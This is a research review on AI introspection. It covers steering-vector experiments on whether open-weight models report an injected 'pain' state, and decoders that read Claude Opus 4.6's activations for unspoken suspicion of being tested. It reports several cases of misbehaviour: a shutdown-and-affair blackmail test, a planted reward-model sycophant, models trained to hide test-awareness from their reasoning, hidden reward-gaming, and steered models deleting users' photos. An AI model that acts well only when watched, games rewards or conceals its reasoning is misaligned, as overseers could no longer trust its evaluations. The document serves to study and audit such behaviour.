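A model's ability to report a state that works like pain would matter more than its ability to tell that someone has made it think about bread, both to researchers who assess the welfare of AI systems and to anyone who relies on a model whose behaviour the state changes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether open-weight models can report such a state. It reuses most of the controls from Ferrara's August 2026 study, which found that eight models couldn't report changes to their own computation.

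### What the pain direction represents

The vector comes from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain in a broad sense, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five are controls, such as fear, anger and bodily sensations that don't hurt. They subtracted the average activations on the control sentences from the average on the pain sentences, then removed the main patterns of variation among the controls, which are unrelated to pain. In each of 25 open-weight models, the main version of the vector separated pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out sentences.

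"Pain" is a label for this direction. Tagliabue and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a model feels anything, and a model could succeed or fail at reporting the direction whether or not it does. The label may also be inaccurate. Ferrara added the direction to Llama-3.1-8B and had the model complete sentences ending in "I feel:". At about the strength used in the earlier work, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" and "stupid". No completion contained "pain", "hurt" or "suffer".

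It is also unclear whose pain the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues found that it was more active when a user insulted or rejected the model than when the user was suffering. Ferrara presented the same 20 insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. The direction responded most strongly to harm aimed at the assistant only in some early and middle layers. In the late layers, it responded more to harm aimed at other people.

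### What a report had to beat

Ferrara gave 120 neutral tasks to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and also tested the two Qwen models with adapters that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop them denying feelings. While each model read a task and wrote its answer, a vector was active at one layer. The dose compares the length of this vector with the usual length of the activations there:

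ρ = ‖added vector‖ / ‖typical activations‖

The doses ran from 0.3 to 1.5, and about 0.6 corresponds to the earlier work. In a new turn, the model chose among five descriptions of its state: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. Ferrara did not add the vector to the question or the report, but it still affected the model's stored results for the task and the answer.

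A model could name pain under these conditions without any access to the state, so Ferrara used four controls:

- Sham runs had no vector.
- Random vectors changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within about 3%. This is a much closer match than in most of the August experiments.
- In the text-only condition, the model saw the answer it had written under the vector's influence, but with no vector anywhere. Whatever it reported had to come from the words.
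- An outside reader, a copy of the model with no vector, judged the emotional tone of the same answer as if another person had written it.

The outside reader was a much harder standard to beat than the text-only condition. At the highest dose, the reader found pain in 15 to 79% of the answers, depending on the model and adapter. In text-only trials at that dose, the models named pain in only 5 of 1,800 when asked about themselves, so they did not apply the evidence in the words to their own case. A report that beat only the text-only condition would therefore be weak evidence of access to the state, but the models mostly failed to beat even that condition.

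### What questioning brought out

Ferrara used three plain questions. One described a research check in which someone might have altered the model's activations, one described the injection of patterns of activity, and one only asked how the model felt. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the smaller models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the pain vector, half of them with the adapter. Without the adapter, it reported in all 17,640 answers that nothing had changed.

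"Pain" may be the wrong word for the direction, so a model might have noticed the state but chosen another option. Ferrara therefore also counted reports of any change. Of 180 combinations involving pain, sadness or fear, only one produced clearly more of these reports than the text-only condition. It was again Llama at the highest dose, with 8 more reports in 120 trials.

The state might also have faded by the time of the question. To test this, Ferrara kept the vector on while the model read the question and answered it. At about the original dose, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At the highest dose, the reports often turned into distressed prose, and Llama named pain in 37.8% of them. But under the same steering, Llama also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the vector affected whatever the model wrote about. *Reinforcement Learning in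 Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that steering with a "punishment" vector induces negative self-reports. A similar control would help show whether those reports are about the model itself.

The results for sadness and fear were a little different. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered models named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when describing the neutral passage. For Qwen2.5-7B with fear at the highest dose, the rates were 37.2% for itself and 7.5% for the passage. So the procedure can detect a difference when there is one, at least for some states.

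Two of the further questions, which Ferrara tried only on the smaller models, belong to adversarial prompting because they leave less room for denial. One made the model choose between two states, with no option of "nothing", and the other was a prefill, "Right now I feel". Neither made the models choose or name pain significantly more often with the vector than from the text alone. The prefill also produced many false positives, as it did for Boris. Even with nothing injected, 90% of Qwen2.5-7B's completions described something other than a normal state. With the same prefill, however, the adapted Qwen model named injected fear in 24% of trials, compared with none from the text.

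A single opening is a weak test of this threshold, because the choice of opening mattered a lot for Cywiński and colleagues' gender model.

### Removing the denial

Default denial is an obvious possible explanation for the missing reports of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the original Qwen2.5-32B eight test questions about itself, and it denied having feelings every time. It stopped doing so entirely after they fine-tuned it on 1,684 pairs. If denial had been the only thing blocking a report of pain, the fine-tuned models should have started reporting it.

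When Ferrara asked the adapted Qwen2.5-7B about injected patterns, it chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90 to 96% of trials, whether the vector was pain, fear, random or absent. The unmodified model had never chosen that option. The adapter had replaced one stock answer with another. An examiner who checked only how often the model reported something would have thought the training had worked.

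This counts against the simplest version of the denial hypothesis, but not every version. The adapter stopped the models from disclaiming feelings in conversation, but it may have left in place another mechanism that makes them more likely to answer "no", such as the gates Macar and colleagues found in Gemma.

### Present in the activations and in behaviour

The information was available when the models failed to report it. At the last token before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. When the model had only the altered text, the same kind of probe reached 58 to 77%. Ferrara did not train a decoder to describe the state in words, but a probe does a similar job for a short list of possible answers, so the state would probably be reportable with a trained decoder.

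The direction also changed what the models did. Tagliabue and colleagues designed a task in which a model must press one of two buttons, each with a stated effect. Ferrara repeated it with one button that permanently deletes the user's poems and photographs of their children. The table gives the percentage of trials in which Qwen2.5-32B, without the adapter, chose the delete button.

| Vector added | Other button turns on a desk lamp | Other button does nothing |
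|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pain | 80.2 | 56.2 |
| Sadness | 29.2 | 55.9 |
| Fear | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Random | 22.5 | 18.8 |

Against the lamp, the effect is fairly specific to pain. Against the button that does nothing, sadness has the same effect.

It is safer to describe the pain vector as disrupting the model's choices than as giving it a motive to lash out or escape. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the vector made their models less likely to press a harmless button that promised relief. When they asked the steered 32B model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one as both on 52% of prompts. The order of the buttons also matters. In a version where the harmful button also promised relief, Ferrara found that the model deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second. A habit of pressing the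 first button can't explain the whole result, since it would give 50% over both orders, and the figure against the lamp is 80.2%.

The vector has a large effect on behaviour, which is enough for a test of self-report. After the choices in the relief version, Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-32B what had changed. In 1,212 trials with the pain vector, including 373 that followed a harmful choice, the model never named pain or reported any change.

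### What training added

Ferrara then trained adapters to report the state on 80 of the tasks and tested them on the other 40. The model saw the same answer in every condition, written without a vector, so the text could not reveal the state. The trained models correctly named pain, sadness and fear on 100% of the new tasks, even with a wording not used in training. Before training, they named none of the three states on the same material. Injected pain is therefore reportable with light fine-tuning under the budget definition.

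In a second experiment, Ferrara trained the smaller models on six directions (pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and a random one) and tested them on five others (sadness, anger, calm, music and another random one). The models still reported the trained directions perfectly on new tasks, but Qwen2.5-7B reported the untrained ones correctly in only 0 to 6% of trials, and Llama in none.

Qwen reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70%. In both cases, it chose the label of the trained direction closest to the new one. If the training had connected a general awareness of internal states to the model's vocabulary, sadness should have been easy to report, because the word was already in that vocabulary and among the options. The training seems instead to have built a mapping from particular vectors to particular labels.

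Another possible explanation, which Ferrara acknowledges, is that the model may have learned never to choose "sadness" because it wasn't the correct answer in any training example. One result suggests this. When the question switched to an untrained first-person wording, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%, though Llama still got none right. We wouldn't expect Qwen's answers from a strict mapping of six vectors to six labels.

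Six directions may be too few. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of the new injections and named 71.2%, with no false positives, so trained reporting can extend to new concepts. *Steering Awareness* also tested its trained Gemma 2 9B on vectors computed by other methods. The model detected 64 to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1 to 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. Even a model trained on many concepts seems to detect injections similar to its training vectors rather than internal changes in general.

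Ferrara's August adapter is consistent with this. After training on 400 random directions, it also detected new ones, though it only had to detect a change, not name it. Training on many examples of one kind of disturbance can evidently teach a model to recognise others of that kind.

The training can also badly damage a model's other abilities. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. An examiner who trains a model this heavily is then questioning a rather different model.

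### The wider null result

The August study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, makes it less likely that the failure is specific to pain, because its alterations had no emotional content. Ferrara scaled, silenced or replaced parts of the models' activations while they worked on items from twelve standard benchmarks. The overall AUROC was about 0.5007, but individual models were uninformative in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B always denied a change, while Mistral 7B claimed one in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of unaltered ones.

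Even the tiny advantage over 0.5 depends on how one treats answers the scoring program couldn't read. Leaving them out gives a d′ of 0.004, and counting them as no evidence of a change gives −0.122. The models produced unreadable answers more often when Ferrara had altered them, so neither figure measures detection alone. In a further test on three of the models, moving the alteration to other layers, or to attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, made no real difference.

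The exception was Qwen2.5-7B's confidence. Its average stated confidence in "no" was 0.858 when nothing had changed and 0.620 when something had. Because of that drop, its confidence separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647, while its answers stayed at chance. The separation is too weak to rely on in any single conversation, and it was the largest of eight such estimates, with no correction for picking the best. But it comes from the model's own output in response to an ordinary question, and an examiner who read only the "no" would have missed it.

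### Do these results conflict with the positive ones?

Claude, Gemma and a Qwen model have detected injected concepts in other researchers' experiments. The closest comparison is with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who mainly used a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained for programming.

| | Ferrara | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
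| Injected vectors | Pain, sadness, fear, random | Nine concepts, including fear and death |
| Place | One layer | 22 layers at once |
| Explanatory document | None | Several, as well as none |
| Answer format | A choice from five options, with other fields | "Yes" or "no" after a supplied opening |
| Main score | The answer given | The probability of "yes" |

The two studies' results hardly differ when the prompt is only the bare question, since injection barely changed the coding model's answer either. The large effect came when the prompt included the document about introspection, and none of Ferrara's prompts includes anything like it. That seems the most important gap, although adding the document might not help, since it made Llama-3.3-70B's answers worse.

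The choice of score also accounts for some of the difference. In the August study, Ferrara always took the model's most probable answer, so a model whose probability of "yes" rose from 1% to 40% would still answer "no" every time. The pain study did measure probabilities in the smaller models. When Ferrara injected joy, calm, ocean or music into Qwen2.5-7B at the highest dose, the matching option often gained more probability than any of the other ten, even though the model's answer seldom became correct. Pain and sadness never showed a clear effect. Using probabilities therefore reduces the difference between the two bodies of work for some states, but not for pain. Ferrara didn't run this test on the 32B model, where the comparison would be most direct.

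Numerical ratings can be more sensitive still. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. Steering a model along the direction for a state moved its rating of that state the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely associated with the probe for its own state than with the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32. A pain rating might well respond to the pain vector, therefore, without showing that the model could tell pain from sadness.

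Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking any rating question, even one about the length of the last answer, shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations. Asking about a state can disturb it, which is a reason to be cautious about both positive and negative results.

The injected states also differ in kind. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built their vectors by asking the model to talk about a concept, so their "fear" is closer to a topic than to being afraid, whereas the pain direction comes from sentences about being in pain. A topic might be easier for a model to report than a state of its own. The traces that ocean and music left in Qwen's probabilities are consistent with that, but joy and calm left traces too. The coding model also identified some concepts far better than others, so a failure to report one direction is weak evidence about whether a model can report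 others.

Several other differences remain untested. Ferrara tried injecting pain at an earlier and a later layer in the smaller models, which still didn't report it, but never injected it at many layers at once. The main reports had to follow a rigid format, which Macar and colleagues found suppressed detection in Gemma. Ferrara let the smaller models answer freely, with no more success, but didn't try this with the 32B model. No one has removed the refusal direction from these models before asking about pain, an edit that raised Gemma's detection rate almost sixfold. Ferrara found little overlap between the pain direction and a rough refusal direction, but a refusal mechanism could block reports of pain even if the two directions differ.

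A researcher could address most of this by injecting both the pain direction and one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' concepts into Qwen2.5-32B, with and without the document, and measuring the probability of each answer. If the model detected the concept but not the pain under the same prompt, the failure would have something to do with pain. If it detected both, that would mean Ferrara's 2,880 trials used the wrong question.

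## Unspoken awareness of being tested: reading a state with a trained decoder

In the pain experiments, Ferrara knew which state was present, having injected it. A model's suspicion that it is being tested arises without being injected, and an examiner can't directly check whether the model had it in a particular conversation. Developers worry about this suspicion because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass its safety tests and then act differently with real users.

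Evaluators usually look for signs that a model suspects a test in the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning became less informative with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Opus 4.6 with the earlier Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked after the conversation, it recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. The drop in spontaneous mentions therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests. The later answers don't show what it suspected during the conversation either, since the question may have prompted it to connect clues it hadn't connected before.

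In its audit before the release, Anthropic also used a trained decoder to read the model's activations.

### From activation to text and back

The decoder is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a passage of English. Training works as follows:

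1. The researchers run ordinary text through the model under study and record an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 word fragments.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation from it.
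4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The model under study doesn't change. If h is the activation, V(h) its description and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

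Fraser-Taliente and colleagues divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation and subtract the result from 1. A perfect decoder would score 1, and their decoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Some early runs drifted into garbled text while the score went up, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown the text without the activation and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser therefore started by imitating an outside reader's guesses. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the rebuilt activations, so the two copies don't seem to have developed a private code.

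### Signs of suspicion in Opus 4.6

In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, it chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random points in each of the model's transcripts and had another model judge whether each description showed awareness of being tested. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts were flagged in a test of destructive behaviour in coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems,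 and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

Flagging a transcript for any one of 50 descriptions makes false positives more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged each description 1% of the time, independently, it would flag about 40% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The low rate of flags on real conversations rules out a false-positive rate near 40% for ordinary text, but text that resembles a test might produce more errors.

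In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the decoder flagged, so the decoder had false negatives. One reason is that a sample of 50 random points can easily miss a short remark in a long answer. But the decoder's descriptions didn't express the suspicion even at points right next to such a remark. Descriptions that show no suspicion are therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

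### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious that it was being tested. They computed a steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the vector raised the rate of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

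The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the decoder reads. A decoder that simply named any concept strong in the activations would pass this check regardless of what Opus 4.6 believed. The rewritten prompts avoid that problem, but they change the text, so the decoder may have picked up that a conversation looked like a test without the model having concluded that it was one. On SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a benchmark's format without suspecting that anyone is examining its behaviour.

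These checks don't include a text-only observer. They also don't include conversations in which the suspicion is known to be present or absent, so they can't give a hit rate or a false-positive rate. The results fit the claim that Opus 4.6 had unspoken suspicions, and the researchers conclude that the decoder can detect them. But they advise using the decoder's rates only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

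There is better evidence that a description can identify something the model uses. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The result was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Still, an examiner could test a suspicion the same way, by editing it out of a description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

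### Auditing a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the decoder on a model with a planted behavior, a version of the reward-model sycophant built on Claude Haiku 3.5. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the mistakes of reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the decoder and less than 3% with other tools.

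The decoder helped the auditor find the objective but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. On a similar model, the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues had revealed habits but not the objective.

The decoder's success depended on which layer it read. When it was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, its output included particular habits but not the objective. The researchers therefore used a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have had such earlier work to guide the choice.

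The planted model had learned about reward models' mistakes from invented documents, including a fictitious study from Oxford. The verbaliser started as a copy of this model, so it had the same knowledge. When a description named the Oxford study, the name could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source would help an auditor looking for a lasting objective, because the planted model's weights also contain that knowledge. The source matters much more for a passing state, such as suspicion in one conversation.

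### Decoders that answer questions

Other decoders answer an examiner's questions about activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They trained a decoder on activations from conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder learned to answer questions about the trait from the activations, and the system prompt supplied the correct answers for training.

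Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the activations it sees. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholders, and the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

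h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a suitable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. But having the model with the encoded instruction write the user's side of the conversation had done far better, so elicitation that takes more work doesn't always give better results.

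Training an oracle takes less computing power than training a natural language autoencoder. An oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 90 GPU-hours, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed about 576, on slightly older chips, for an autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the autoencoder needs no labelled answers and no question. This helps when the examiner doesn't know what to ask, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it also makes the output better evidence. An oracle asked whether a model suspects a test can guess from the question, whereas an autoencoder gets no such hint. When they trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10 points.

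### Whether the decoder already knew the answer

A decoder is itself a language model, with knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, whether such decoders provide anything that isn't available from the input text. (This is a different Li from the one who trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes.)

A benchmark used in earlier studies contains questions about facts such as a country's currency. A Llama decoder trained on LatentQA data averaged 64% when it read activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama averaged the same when given only the text. With Ministral, the text alone gave a better score, 68% to 61%. Good scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a decoder reveals anything about the model's internal processing.

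Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat the decoder on four of the six kinds of question. A decoder could recover the prompt and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls a text-inversion confound.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues taught the target about fictional people and gave it prompts containing their names. The decoder then had to report six facts about each person, such as a favourite food. The table shows the decoder's lowest and highest accuracy across the six facts.

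| What the target had learned | What the decoder had learned | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit each person's name | Nothing about these people | 1–72% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Nothing about these people | 0–8% |
| Invented facts | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Nothing about these people | Invented facts | 12–45% |

The last row is the most worrying because the decoder gave correct answers that the target could not have known. Some may have been lucky guesses, since each fact had at most ten possible values in that experiment, but an examiner would have attributed all of them to the target.

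Karvonen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with shuffled facts. Their oracles were trained only on the original models' activations, without the shuffled facts, and the prompt gave only a name. The oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Neither the prompt nor the oracles' training data contained the answers, so some of the information must have come from the activations. This is good evidence against the claim that decoders only repeat what is in their training data or the prompt, but most of the answers were still wrong, and the oracles often guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

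Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a different defence of the autoencoder. They argue that it sees a single activation instead of the whole conversation, so it should be less able to draw conclusions that the model had not drawn. Its descriptions are also too short to reproduce a long text. But a decoder could often guess that a conversation is a test from a few cues about its format.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that autoencoders can beat a text-only reader. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions revealed things Qwen couldn't or wouldn't say. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents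 alone, so a stronger outside reader could have worked out much of what the descriptions revealed.

Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who compared ways to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including autoencoders, predicted this no better than reading the transcript did. Even a correct report of suspicion may therefore reveal little about whether the suspicion affected what the model did.

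### A suspicion with a label

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When they stated in the system prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset they tested this way.

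They used decoders and simpler tools to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. All the tools were built on the original Qwen model, so they contained no information about what the symbol meant. The table gives the median AUROC over four sets of prompts for the best version of each tool.

| Tool | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens) | 0.717 |
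| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| Original model in the oracle's role, without its adapter | 0.580 |

These scores overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers picked the best of many versions using the same labels used to score them. On one of the four sets, none of the tools clearly beat chance. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so such a test needs a text-only control.

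This shows that an oracle's answer about suspicion is unreliable even when the cues are fairly obvious. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that oracles can also fail to put into words a concept that is present in the activations. Donnelly and colleagues' result doesn't refute the findings on Opus 4.6, though, because they didn't test a natural language autoencoder and their symbol mostly follows the cues of an exam question. The symbol hardly ever appeared in scenarios like the blackmail test, even when the system prompt said that the conversation was an evaluation.

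### The model under study still says nothing

A decoder usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, so its output could be seen as the model's own report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this view with evidence that a model trained to explain a target's computations does better if it is a copy of the target than if it is a different model, even a more capable one.

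Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows automatically from the shared architecture. A copy already represents information in the same format as the target, so it has less to learn before it can read the target's activations. Two results fit this explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, explainers did better the more closely they resembled the target. And when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was 0 to 20%, compared with 41 to 84% for a Llama decoder. Models don't need a compatible format if they only have to answer questions in text, and in that setting *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage. After training on the same data, Qwen and Llama models each predicted their own behaviour no better than the other model did.

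The decoder is also a different model from the one under study once it has been trained, and it receives an input that no user could type. Opus 4.6 itself did not mention a test in the relevant transcripts. If the decoder is right, the suspicion is reportable with decoder training, but only if "report" is extended to include the decoder's words. Opus 4.6's answers to the institute's follow-up questions are better evidence of what it can say for itself, though it may have worked out the answer afterwards.

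### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues described the general difficulty in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or training an AI system to report what it knows even when its trainers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal treatment in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. For a question about some fact Y, the answer y is honest if the system itself considers it at least as probable as any other answer y′:

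P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

An honest answer is the one the system itself considers most probable, so it can be false. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable, which generalises the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues. Suppose an engineer trains a system to label code as correct or faulty. It may learn to report faults, or only the faults the engineer would notice. These behaviours differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

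Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such training:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favour one optimal system over another may produce an evaluation simulator.

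The "impossibility" therefore means that an honest system can't be guaranteed, though one may still result. The proofs also assume that the system and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, and they don't rule out training that selects systems by their internal workings.

Both results are relevant to activation oracles. Suppose researchers train an oracle to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, and label every benchmark conversation "yes". Some labels will be wrong, because the model won't always notice the test. These errors are predictable from the text, so the oracle will score best by reporting whether the conversation is a benchmark. Labels taken from system prompts about pirates may contain no errors, but then the second result applies. An oracle that learned to predict what a reader would conclude from the conversation could do just as well in training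 as one that reports what the model represents.

The natural language autoencoder is trained without labels, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But its training also doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true, because it penalizes a false claim only if the claim makes the rebuilt activation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many specific claims about the text were false, such as quotations that didn't appear in it. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their decoders. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased with the same kind of training on three other model families, although the descriptions also became more useful for predicting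 behaviour.

Rebuilding an activation accurately from its description may require only enough detail to distinguish it from other activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can allow accurate rebuilding while being wrong about what the activation does in the model. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released decoder, using its reconstructor to rank descriptions. The true description ranked above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it ranked above a fluent description with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

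Denamganaï proposes training and testing decoders against such rival claims. For Opus 4.6, a suitable pair would be "the model recognises the format of a benchmark" and "the model suspects that it is being tested". That would be a harder test than Denamganaï's, in which one could tell from the conversation which claim was false.

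## Why the thresholds disagree about concealment and inability

Researchers have tried to elicit the six states below, and the results depend heavily on the threshold. "Reported" means that some procedure at that threshold outperformed its controls, even if it failed more often than it worked.

| State | Plain prompting | Adversarial prompting | Light fine-tuning | Decoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
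| Secret word learned in training | Not reported | Reported, but only in translation after a prefill | Not tried | Reported 21% of the time |
| Objective in GPT-4.1's system prompt | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Not tried |
| AuditBench habits, after training to deny them | Mostly not reported | Mostly not reported | Reported | Reported for some habits |
| Concept injected into Gemma | Reported 11% of the time | Reported after a prefill | Reported | Not tried |
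| Pain injected into Llama and Qwen | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Not tried |
| Opus 4.6's suspicion of a test | Unclear | Not tried | Not tried | Unclear |

The table's entries don't all reflect equal effort at elicitation. Li and colleagues could try only a weak form of prefilling on GPT-4.1, so "not reported" means little there. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the tests only when asked about them afterwards, and nobody knows the decoder's error rates. An especially useful missing entry would come from training the secret-word model to admit factual mistakes, as Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1. It would show whether that method works on a secret that exists only in the weights.

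### Four causes of silence

A model may fail to report a state for four reasons. It may not have the state, or it may have the state but be unable to put it into words. It may also be able to report the state but deny it by default, or conceal it to keep a particular secret.

Researchers who have planted a state in a model can easily overlook that it may be absent during a particular conversation. When Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word model refuses a direct question, its activations may not contain the word. An examiner who doesn't find the word there can correctly conclude that it was absent during that conversation, but not that the model has no secret.

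Injected pain is the best candidate for a state that a model represents but cannot report. Ferrara traced it to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, just before the model produces its answer. A probe at that layer distinguished between pain, four other injected states, a random vector and no vector with 99.5% accuracy. Yet the pain vector changed the log-probability of the answer "pain" by only −0.01. The joy and ocean vectors raised the log-probabilities of their own answers by 1.06 and 2.22, though some of that came from the altered text.

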